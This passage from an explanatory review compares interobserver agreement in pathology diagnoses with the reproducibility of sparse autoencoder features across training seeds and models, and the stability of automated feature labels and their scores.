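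At least seven of the ten specialists agreed on the group for 38 of the biopsies. Lane, Johnson and colleagues (2001), in *Interobserver reproducibility of Gleason grading of prostatic carcinoma* (usually cited under the name of their co-author William Allsbrook), sent those 38 to 41 general pathologists in Georgia. The generalists' kappa was 0.435, ranging from 0.00 to 0.88. They agreed less than the specialists even though they didn't have to grade the eight hardest biopsies, so the gap would probably have been wider if both groups had graded the same set. The weighted kappas of 0.56 to 0.70 in the specialist paper aren't comparable with 0.435, so they can't be used to measure the gap.

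The evidence from breast pathology is weaker. Experts matched the panel 79% of the time and non-experts 74%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.055). Pathologists counted as experts if they had completed a fellowship in breast pathology or said that colleagues considered them experts. Weekly caseload was a clearer predictor. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read at least 20, although only nine pathologists read that many.

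Specialists may also agree with each other partly because they share a tendency to overdiagnose. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* (2024) reports that skin specialists were more likely than general surgical pathologists to call a borderline lesion a thin melanoma rather than a mole. The review suggests that the specialists' greater alertness to early melanoma may contribute to overdiagnosis.

### Borderline cases, vague criteria, thresholds and missed tissue

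Some slides are borderline. Breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, as Elmore and colleagues note, and the diagnostic categories divide that range. A pathologist may diagnose tissue near a dividing line differently on a second reading. Better definitions could move or sharpen the line, but some cases would still fall near it. I suspect this explains much of the disagreement between pathologists' own first and second readings in class II.

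When criteria are vague, experts can also disagree about what a category means. One example is cribriform prostate cancer, in which the glands look like a sieve and could count as Gleason pattern 3 or the more serious pattern 4. For *Grading of invasive cribriform carcinoma on prostate needle biopsy* (2008), researchers searched 3,590 cancers for biopsies that might be pattern 3, picked 30, and sent 36 images of them to ten experts. At least seven experts agreed on 24 of the images, and they chose pattern 4 for 23 of those. The breast and skin studies gave participants no standard definitions, so neither can show how much of the disagreement came from differing criteria.

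Pathologists can also share a definition but set different thresholds for applying it, and their disagreements then run in one direction. In the cervical study, the pathologists at the clinical centers gave consistently more severe diagnoses than the reviewers. The general pathologists in Georgia graded 47% of the biopsies that the specialists had scored 5–6 too low, and 47% of those scored 7. Haggenmüller's eight experts all saw the same slides, but one diagnosed non-invasive melanoma in 4.7% of the lesions and another in 18.6%.

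Pathologists differ similarly in routine practice. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* describes four US laboratories that served similar populations and together read over 46,000 samples. The share reported as abnormal ranged from 3.8% to 9.9% across the laboratories. *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* reports that in one Dutch laboratory, one pathologist gave the middle grade to 15.4% of DCIS cases and a colleague gave it to 76.9%. Some of that difference must be chance, because many of the pathologists had graded fewer than 20 cases and each had different patients.

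Finally, the abnormal tissue may not be on the slide, or the pathologist may overlook it. When everybody reads the same slide, as in most of these studies, only overlooking it can cause disagreement. Outside such studies, slides commonly miss the abnormal tissue. *Productive or Transforming?* (2026), a review of cervical screening, reports that in the trials of the HPV vaccine Gardasil, small biopsies had underestimated about 40% of the most serious precancers that surgeons later removed. It also reports that of 559 women who had surgery because a biopsy showed a moderate or severe precancer, 18.2% had no lesion in the removed tissue. The biopsy may have removed the whole lesion, the surgeon may have missed it, or the first diagnosis may have been wrong.

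### When the correct answer is a panel's opinion

The breast study's three panel members first read all 240 biopsies independently and agreed unanimously on 180. They settled the rest by discussion in four day-long meetings. Their initial diagnoses matched the final consensus 90.3% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia. These figures are inflated because each expert helped decide the consensus.

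In one biopsy that was mostly DCIS, two of the three experts had missed a tiny focus of invasive cancer, and the meeting confirmed that it was there. But when experts argue about whether borderline cells count as atypia, they may all see the same cells and still have to choose a name for them. Both kinds of case appear in the data as "the reference diagnosis".

A pathologist who differs from the panel may therefore be wrong or may only have a different threshold. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the participants' diagnoses do. They also replaced the consensus with the participants' most common answer for 17 biopsies where the two differed and the panel had initially been split, and the results barely changed. The skin study used three standards: the panel's diagnosis, the most common answer among participants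 with specialist training, and the most common answer among all participants. More than 40% of answers in classes II, III and IV were discordant with each standard, so the low agreement doesn't come from one eccentric panel. But all three standards are opinions about the same slides, and none of them shows which lesions would have become dangerous. That is hard to find out because treatment usually removes the lesion.

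The rule for breaking ties can also affect the standard. Fewer than five of Haggenmüller's experts agreed on 72 lesions, so the most experienced one decided the diagnosis. That expert also diagnosed invasive melanoma most often and non-invasive melanoma least often. Of the 72 lesions, 37 were labelled invasive melanoma and 6 non-invasive melanoma. The study reports that the experts had no majority on 33% of the thinnest invasive melanomas, so those lesions count as invasive because of one person's decision.

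### How the choice of cases changes the figures

Researchers often include more difficult cases than pathologists normally see, because otherwise they would have too few to study. Ordinary moles and other class I lesions made up 10% of the skin study's slides but 83.1% of the diagnoses at a large US health plan. On the study's slides, pathologists matched the panel 52% of the time. Elmore and colleagues estimated what the figure would be in practice by weighting each class by how common it is:

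$$0.831 \times 0.92 + 0.083 \times 0.25 + 0.045 \times 0.40 + 0.022 \times 0.43 + 0.019 \times 0.72 \approx 0.83$$

Their published estimate is 82.8%, slightly below the 83.1% that someone would score by answering "class I" every time without looking at the slides. Kappa, calculated from the published table, is nearly the same for the study's slides (about 0.41) and the realistic mix (about 0.42). By the same published estimate, the panel would confirm far fewer of the intermediate diagnoses made in practice, only 26% in class II and 35% in class III.

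*Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (2024) used an even more extreme selection of cases. Its 13 breast experts in the UK and Ireland reviewed ten biopsies on which local groups had already failed to agree. Experts who disagree on cases like these could still agree on nearly everything else they see in a week. Lane and colleagues instead used only biopsies on which most specialists had agreed.

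For the same reason, the rise in kappa from 0.42 in the 2017 skin study to 0.70 in the 2025 one isn't evidence that pathologists have improved. The German hospitals in the 2025 study collected lesions consecutively instead of adding difficult ones. The readers were all experts, and they had four categories, including a catch-all for other diagnoses, instead of five.

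## Do new training runs and other models contain the same features?

The pathologists in these studies disagreed about the same slides, but two interpretability analysts who have each trained a dictionary may not have the same features to label. Since early 2025, several groups have measured how often this happens, and their results at first seem hard to reconcile.

### Matching features between two dictionaries

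Feature numbers are arbitrary, so researchers compare decoder vectors instead, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\lVert d \rVert \, \lVert d' \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Among 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions (the length of GPT-2's activation vectors), the one closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

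The simplest matching rule pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other dictionary, but this can match two features to the same one. Suppose A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.20 with B2. This rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. A one-to-one assignment instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this gives the highest total similarity, 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best such assignment for whole dictionaries. The choice of rule makes little difference to the results below.

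Researchers then need a cutoff for calling two features the same. Most use a cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far above chance but not very strict. The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, and at 0.7 that share is only about half. A general plural feature and a plural feature specialized in mathematics could plausibly pass.

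In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter rule. They match the dictionaries twice, once by decoder vectors and once by encoder vectors, which determine when a feature becomes active. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), 48% of features in one set of SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% were shared under the stricter rule.

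### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared 42% of their features. For larger SAEs, with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They also trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model and found that about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The unmatched share was levelling off as they added SAEs, and the formula that fitted it best had a constant term, which suggests that some features would stay unmatched however many SAEs one trained.

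Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, were more optimistic. They report the average cosine over all matched pairs, which was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. (A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it does not need the sparsity penalty $\lambda$.)

In the largest of these experiments, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About half of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and roughly a tenth reappeared in 5% or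 fewer.

| Study | Model and location | Features | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Share matched by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP | 32,768 | Share matched by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M, residual stream | 16,384 | Share matched by encoder and decoder | under 2% |
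| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Share matched by decoder only | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean decoder cosine | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 65,536 | Mean decoder cosine | 0.79 |

(The residual stream is the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to.)

The 30% figure is a share above a threshold and the 0.80 figure is a mean, so they are not a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of the same thing. The same set of pairs can have a low share and a high mean. For example, if 40% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.65, the mean would be 0.77, but only 40% of pairs would be above 0.7.

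The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference. In Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, 83% of matched pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58, so a large majority would probably pass 0.7 as well. Their SAEs were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and took their input from a different part of the model, and the team chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. The most consistent TopK setting on Pythia was $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried. This fits Paulo and Belrose's findings that overlap falls as $k$ or the number of features rises, and that it rises with longer training. Training length should have favored Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, which were trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for Song and colleagues'.

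Jedryszek and Crook's result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Their SAEs were also TopK, with 16,384 features, on a smaller model from the same Pythia family, yet the average feature's closest match had a cosine of at most 0.32, compared with 0.82 for Song and colleagues. They used higher values of $k$ (40 to 320) and a different layer, but it isn't clear whether those differences fully explain the gap. For now, reproducibility under one training recipe is weak evidence of reproducibility under another.

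Jedryszek and Crook also tried a remedy, a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, which raised the strictly shared portion from under 2% to about 35% of the features still in use. But at $k = 40$ only 1,699 of the 16,384 features were still in use, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

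### Common features reappear more often, and so do their labels

Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs from two TopK dictionaries by how often the features were active. The mean cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest features, which were active on at most 2.4 tokens per million, and rose steadily to 0.96 for the 33 most common. A second analyst is therefore least likely to find the rare features, which is a problem for anyone looking for signs of unusual behavior.

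They also checked whether matched features receive similar labels. A language model labeled the features in both dictionaries. For 20 pairs from each range of cosine similarity, another model rated how similar the two labels were on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Cosine of the pair | Number of pairs | Mean label similarity (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
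| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The low scores for distant pairs are a useful baseline because they show that the judge didn't rate all labels as alike. The top band is too wide to show what to expect from a pair just above 0.7.

A feature that fails to reappear can still have a good label. One of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched features was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, had a label about small groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary would not have known to look for a citation feature.

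However, stable and unstable features tend to have different kinds of labels. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of labels for unstable features, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and in 11% of labels for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5, given only the labels, sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy. The unstable features also had less effect on the model. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's next-word predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often.

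The same team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Hardly any features were stable, but labels could still get high detection scores. A high score is therefore no evidence that a feature will reappear when the SAE is retrained.

### Are TopK SAEs more stable or less?

Studies contradict each other on whether standard SAEs, which use ReLU and a sparsity penalty, reproduce features across seeds better than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs shared more features across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues also found standard SAEs more stable, with 81% of their features stable against 52% for TopK at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on two models. The mean cosine similarity was 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for standard SAEs on Pythia 160M, and 0.79 and 0.57 on Gemma 2 2B.

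In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, a standard SAE was more stable than a TopK SAE (76% against 62%) even though both explained about 86% of the variance in the activations. The standard SAE needed about 91 active features per token, compared with 32 for the TopK SAE. This result suggests that standard SAEs are not more stable only because they explain less of the variance, as the standard SAE did in the original comparison (83% against 89%).

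Dead features are a more promising explanation. They are never or almost never active, so their decoder vectors are close to arbitrary. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many of them, and a mean over all pairs includes them. If half of a dictionary were dead and matched at 0.10 while the other half matched at 0.85, the mean would be about 0.47, even though an analyst would see only features from the stable half. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an extra term that revives dead features.

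The choice of model could also be responsible, since both results in favor of standard SAEs come from GPT-2, which Song and colleagues didn't test. Their standard SAE on Pythia also did best at the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, so an even stronger one might have done better. Repeating their comparison on GPT-2, with dead features counted separately, would probably settle most of this.

### Unstable features may be different axes for the same space

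When a feature fails to reappear, the second SAE may have missed something, or it may have described the same thing in other terms. Imagine that one dictionary covers a three-dimensional region of the activation space with three perpendicular decoder vectors. A second dictionary could cover exactly the same region with these three, written in the coordinates of the first:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

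They are also perpendicular to one another, and each has a cosine of at most 0.67 with any of the original three. The two dictionaries therefore share no features under the 0.7 rule, although they can represent exactly the same points.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that much of the instability in real SAEs is of this kind. They built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary ones almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the plane was reproducible.

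The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut. Unstable features there fill the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. Two regions that large will overlap a good deal by chance, because a random 450-dimensional subspace already captures 59% of an average vector's squared length. A simple classifier provides more convincing evidence. It was trained to pick out the unstable features of one dictionary from their decoder vectors, and it worked almost as well on a dictionary from another seed. Unstable features evidently lie in much the same part of the space each time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

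If they are mostly right, labeling the region might be better than labeling individual features. A feature for "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" may never appear in another dictionary, but a label like "how words begin" could apply to a group of features in every dictionary.

Another option is to keep only the features that reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that had reappeared most often, and briefly trained the result as a new SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and its mean detection score was slightly higher (0.85 against 0.82), though it did slightly worse on two tests that involve switching features off. During the final training, some features drifted back toward less reproducible directions, so those directions must help somewhat with reconstruction. The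 method requires training several SAEs instead of one, but the results suggest that a shared vocabulary could admit features based on whether they reappear.

### Is there a canonical set of features?

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete, and made of units that cannot be divided further. Many researchers had hoped they would. As Gerasimov and colleagues summarize the argument, features change with the size of the dictionary, and features from different dictionaries can be combined. A second SAE, trained on the decoder vectors of the first, can also split features into smaller parts. For example, a feature for plural nouns in mathematics might split into one for plurals and one for mathematics. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, and that other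 ways may be just as good.

Song and colleagues reply that inconsistency comes at least partly from how people train SAEs. Their mathematical argument covers TopK SAEs in ideal conditions, where the SAE reconstructs its data perfectly and no two different codes with at most $k$ active features produce the same output (the spark condition). If the data is also varied enough, any two SAEs that meet these conditions must have the same dictionary of features, except for the features' order and scaling.

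The "sufficiently varied" condition is demanding. For a dictionary of size $n$, the theorem relies on a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes. With 16,384 features and $k = 20$, that is about $10^{133}$ codes, while the SAEs were trained on $5 \times 10^8$ tokens. Fewer codes might suffice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and Song and colleagues describe their results on real models as evidence of approximate consistency rather than a formal guarantee.

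Their experiments with artificial data are more informative because the true features are known. When the SAE had room for 160 features and only 80 existed, its features matched the true ones with a mean cosine of 0.95 but matched those of another run at only 0.77. Each run had learned several near-copies of the true features, and the copies differed between runs. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that there is no true set of features. However, more training doesn't seem to eliminate the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data a thousandfold, to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8%.

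The two sides also partly answer different questions. Song and colleagues keep the size of the dictionary fixed. A recipe that returned the same 16,384 features every time would meet their standard, but Leask and colleagues could still object that the same recipe with 65,536 features divides the model's activations differently. Song and colleagues' weaker standard may be enough for labeling. Two analysts can refer to the same feature if they use the same recipe and size, whether or not that size is the right one. But they couldn't expect their labels to apply to someone else's larger dictionary.

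Some of the demand for a canonical set of features may be fading. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team shifted over the past year from decomposing models completely to work with nearer-term uses in safety, such as monitoring. Monitoring depends more on a few reliable labels than on a complete list.

### Neurons need no dictionary

Labeling neurons would avoid the problem of seeds, but only if people can interpret the neurons. When Anthropic (2023) gave up on neurons as units, the median neuron in the small one-layer model it studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, according to Cammarata, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

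His own estimate for a modern model, Qwen3-32B, is very different. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits behind these figures preliminary, and the 90% depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Two analysts who drew the line in different places would label it differently, so using neurons removes only one of the sources of disagreement.

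Tigges and colleagues report that a judge given only a neuron's description can tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy contrast, and the descriptions "plural nouns in mathematics" and "mathematics" would probably both pass for the same neuron. It is also not certain why the neurons look selective. Some models send each token to a few of many specialized blocks, called experts. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because similar tokens had already been sent to the same expert. They haven't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, but they plan a labeling study to test the 90% figure.

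Neurons may not replace dictionaries everywhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into their neurons. If that is right, both camps could be correct about the part of the model they study, because most of the SAEs in the table above read the residual stream. Each neuron does add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and Shone and Dunlap found that this output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A label for a neuron's output could therefore be useful beyond that neuron's layer.

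A model trained from scratch has new neurons, but each neuron in a fine-tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the original. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare these pairs and conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions from the original training. If so, the old labels would be a reasonable starting point, but someone would still have to check them.

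Models trained from scratch have no such correspondence, and there may not be a one-to-one match to find. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had several neurons in its place, each for a particular kind. The label "cars" would fit the neuron in a smaller version but would be too broad for any of the neurons that replaced it in a larger one.

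### Different models have no common axes

Decoder vectors from two different models can't be compared directly. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 entries and Gemma 2 2B's have 2,304, so the cosine between them is undefined. Even when two models' vectors have the same number of entries, nothing makes the hundredth entry in one correspond to the hundredth in the other. Researchers have three main ways around this.

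**Matching by activations.** The most direct approach is to run both models on the same text and compare when their features are active. If $h_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ in the first model at position $t$, and $g_j(t)$ that of feature $j$ in the second, each feature's partner is the one with the highest correlation:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (h_i(t) - \bar{h}_i)(g_j(t) - \bar{g}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (h_i(t) - \bar{h}_i)^2 \, \sum_t (g_j(t) - \bar{g}_j)^2}}$$

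This works even if the models don't share axes, as long as they process the same text. Models often split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first have to line up the positions, for example by comparing whole words.

Rare features are a problem here too. A feature that is active on two tokens per million gives only 20 examples in a 10-million-token corpus, so a few coincidences can determine which feature it is matched with in the other model. An unrepresentative corpus can also produce misleading matches. If most of its plural nouns come from mathematics papers, a plural feature in one model may correlate best with a mathematics feature in the other. The correlation would be real in that corpus, but the transferred label would be wrong for other text, such as a novel.

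**Training one dictionary for both models.** Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders for this in 2024. A crosscoder reads the activations of both models, $x^A$ and $x^B$, computes a single code, and reconstructs both from it:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^A x^A + W_E^B x^B + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x}^A = W_D^A h + b_D^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_D^B h + b_D^B$$

Each feature now has one number, one activation and two decoder vectors, one for each model, so features no longer need to be matched between models. If a feature is useful for only one model, training can shrink its decoder vector for the other to almost zero. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors then shows which model the feature belongs to.

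A single label for both models is convenient, but it can hide a failure. Because the code depends on both models' activations together, a label can predict $h_i$ well even if nearly all of the information came from model A. Universal SAEs avoid this by encoding one model at a time and requiring each code to reconstruct the activations of all the models. An analyst can then check whether feature 12 is active on the same texts when the code comes from A and when it comes from B.

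Either way, the shared features partly result from the joint training, which rewards features that serve several models. They presumably also depend on the seed, as features in ordinary SAEs do, and adding another model later requires more training.

**Learning a map between the models.** The remaining approach keeps the existing dictionaries and learns a translation. Researchers run both models on the same text and look for a matrix $M$ that turns activations of the first into activations of the second, by minimizing

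$$\sum_t \lVert M x^A_t - x^B_t \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert M \rVert^2$$

where the second term keeps the entries of $M$ small. Applying $M$ to the decoder vector of a feature in A gives a direction in B, which they can compare with B's decoder vectors by cosine similarity as before.

This takes little compute, but a good overall fit is only weak evidence that any particular feature is translated correctly. The error is summed over all tokens, so common features dominate it, and the matrix can get a rare feature quite wrong while barely increasing the total. When it does, the translated direction is likely to shift toward a more common related feature, so that "plural nouns in mathematics" becomes "mathematics". Translating from a larger model to a smaller one must also lose information, since a map from 2,304 dimensions to 768 sends at least 1,536 of them to zero.

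Whichever method they use, researchers have to make sure that a match isn't an accident of how the dictionaries were made. Paulo and Belrose give an example from within one model. Another group had matched features between neighboring layers of Gemma 2 using a published collection of SAEs, but Google DeepMind had started every SAE in that collection from the same seed, so some features may have matched because they had the same initial weights.

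### Does the label still work after the match?

Someone who wants to reuse a label mostly needs to know whether it predicts when the matched feature is active. Neither Song and colleagues nor Paulo and Belrose tested this, even for two dictionaries from the same model. Song and colleagues compared the wording of two labels, and Paulo and Belrose scored each label on the feature it was written for. Gerasimov and colleagues mention an anonymous 2026 paper that comes closer. It evaluates matches between seeds by whether switching off either feature has the same effect and whether one can replace the other, but it doesn't involve labels.

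The missing experiment would be simple to run with existing tools. Take the label of a feature in dictionary A, give it to a scorer along with texts that do and don't activate the matched feature in dictionary B, and compute the detection score. The result needs two comparisons, one with the score of B's own label and one with the score of some other label that ought to do worse. A natural summary is

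$$T = \frac{s_{\text{transferred}} - s_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{control}}}$$

which is 1 if the borrowed label works as well as B's own and 0 if it works no better than the control.

The result would depend largely on the choice of control label. Suppose B's own label, "plural nouns in mathematics", scores 0.85 and the borrowed label, "plural nouns", scores 0.80. Against an unrelated label that scores 0.55, $T$ is 0.83, and the transfer looks like a success. Against the label of a neighboring feature, "mathematical terms", which might score 0.78, $T$ is only 0.29. An analyst deciding which of several similar features in a new dictionary should inherit the name needs the second figure.

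## Does automated labeling give the same result when repeated?

Analysts who share a published dictionary can still get different labels when they rerun the labeling procedure, and the scores meant to show which labels are good can also change. Van der Ben and colleagues relabeled and rescored the same features, changing one step at a time, and found that the scores depend heavily on which texts the procedure happens to pick. Fewer studies have checked whether the meaning of the labels changes.

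### Changing one step at a time

The team used a dictionary of 16,384 features for Pythia-160M and one of 65,536 for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. In the standard setup, Google's Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the labels, basing each label on ten texts from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

The first experiment replaced the Pile with C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub. The second kept the Pile but drew the ten texts at random, five times. The third replaced Gemini Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, and the fourth used Gemini Flash to reword the labels.

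For each experiment, the team calculated an ICC, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between features. They treated values below 0.50 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as good. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
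| Draw of texts | 0.178 / 0.071 | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one feature differ as much as scores of different features do. This happened for the simulation and purity scores when the draw changed, so a single score of either kind gave almost no information about the feature.

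Detection scores held up fairly well when the explainer or the wording changed but the texts stayed the same, which resembles asking for a second opinion on the same slide. They held up badly when new texts were drawn, which is more like cutting another slice from the same tumor.

Fuzzing did badly in every case, even when only the wording changed. But its average scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, and guessing would score 0.5. If the scorer can barely do the task, its scores can't separate one feature from another.

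### How much of this is noise?

An ICC also depends on how widely the features' scores are spread. The experiments differed in this, so their ICCs aren't directly comparable. The noise can be estimated separately, by multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by $\sqrt{1 - \mathrm{ICC}}$. Applied to the published figures for Pythia, this gives:

| What changed | Detection: spread | Detection: noise | Simulation: spread | Simulation: noise |
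|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Draw of texts | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Explainer | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Wording | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The ICCs give an accurate impression of simulation. Changing the texts adds about three times as much noise as changing the explainer or the wording.

For detection, the ICCs are misleading. A new draw and a new wording both move a score by about 0.05, but their ICCs are 0.178 and 0.824 because scores varied more across features in the wording experiment. Apertus shows the same pattern, with noise of about 0.05 and 0.04 and ICCs of 0.071 and 0.926. Draws and explainers can be compared more fairly, because the spread of scores across features was nearly the same in both experiments. A new draw adds about twice as much noise as a new explainer.

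The detection test was also short, with yes-or-no answers for ten activating texts and ten others. One changed answer moves the score by 0.05, which is about as large as the typical difference between two features. Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts per feature, and their median detection score was 0.74, compared with averages of 0.60 to 0.63 in the draw experiment. A longer test would probably have a higher ICC.

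A standard formula predicts how much averaging would help. If the draws are independent, the ICC of an average over $m$ draws is

$$\mathrm{ICC}_m = \frac{m \cdot \mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

To reach 0.75 for detection, an analyst would need 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.

Average simulation scores also varied widely between draws. Across the five draws, they were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to produce such similar sequences by chance, so something about each draw must have moved the scores of nearly all the features together. Perhaps the same random numbers picked the same positions from every feature's list of texts. The type of ICC that the team used for draws counts a shared shift as error, but even without the shift, the ICCs for simulation would be very low, at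 roughly 0.12 and 0.04.

### Steady averages, different top tens

Average detection scores barely changed, staying between 0.61 and 0.63 across the draws on Pythia and between 0.66 and 0.69 across the corpora. But an average can stay the same while the scores of individual features change, for example if one feature goes from 0.70 to 0.55 and another from 0.55 to 0.70.

To see whether this happened, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from each run. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, then divided that by its expected value for two random lists. They call this ratio the lift, and a lift of 1 is chance level. For detection, the lift between draws was 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus, so two top-ten lists shared less than one feature on average. Between wordings, the lift was above 42 on both models, and the lists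 shared about nine features.

Changing the explainer gave lifts of only 2.56 and 6.07, or roughly one and two shared features, despite the good ICCs. Ties are probably part of the reason, since detection scores move in large steps. A researcher who wants the ten best-labeled features would still get a mostly different list from each explainer.

The team recommends a stability check before anyone interprets such scores. The researcher repeats the labeling and scoring several times, varying one thing, by default the draw, and calculates the ICC and the lift. Scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.50 and the lift at least 2, which the team regards as a minimum. The lift threshold is lenient, because the lift of 2.09 would pass. But the check takes little time or compute, since the whole draw experiment on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours.

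### Can the scores compare SAE designs?

Researchers also use average scores to argue that one SAE design produces more interpretable features than another. The team therefore estimated how much of the variance comes from the design and how much from the labeling procedure. They compared the standard SAE, BatchTopK (a version of TopK), and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one).

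| Score and model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Pythia | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Detection, Apertus | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Simulation, Pythia | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Simulation, Apertus | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |

(The paper's running text gives slightly different values for some of these, such as 11% instead of 15%.)

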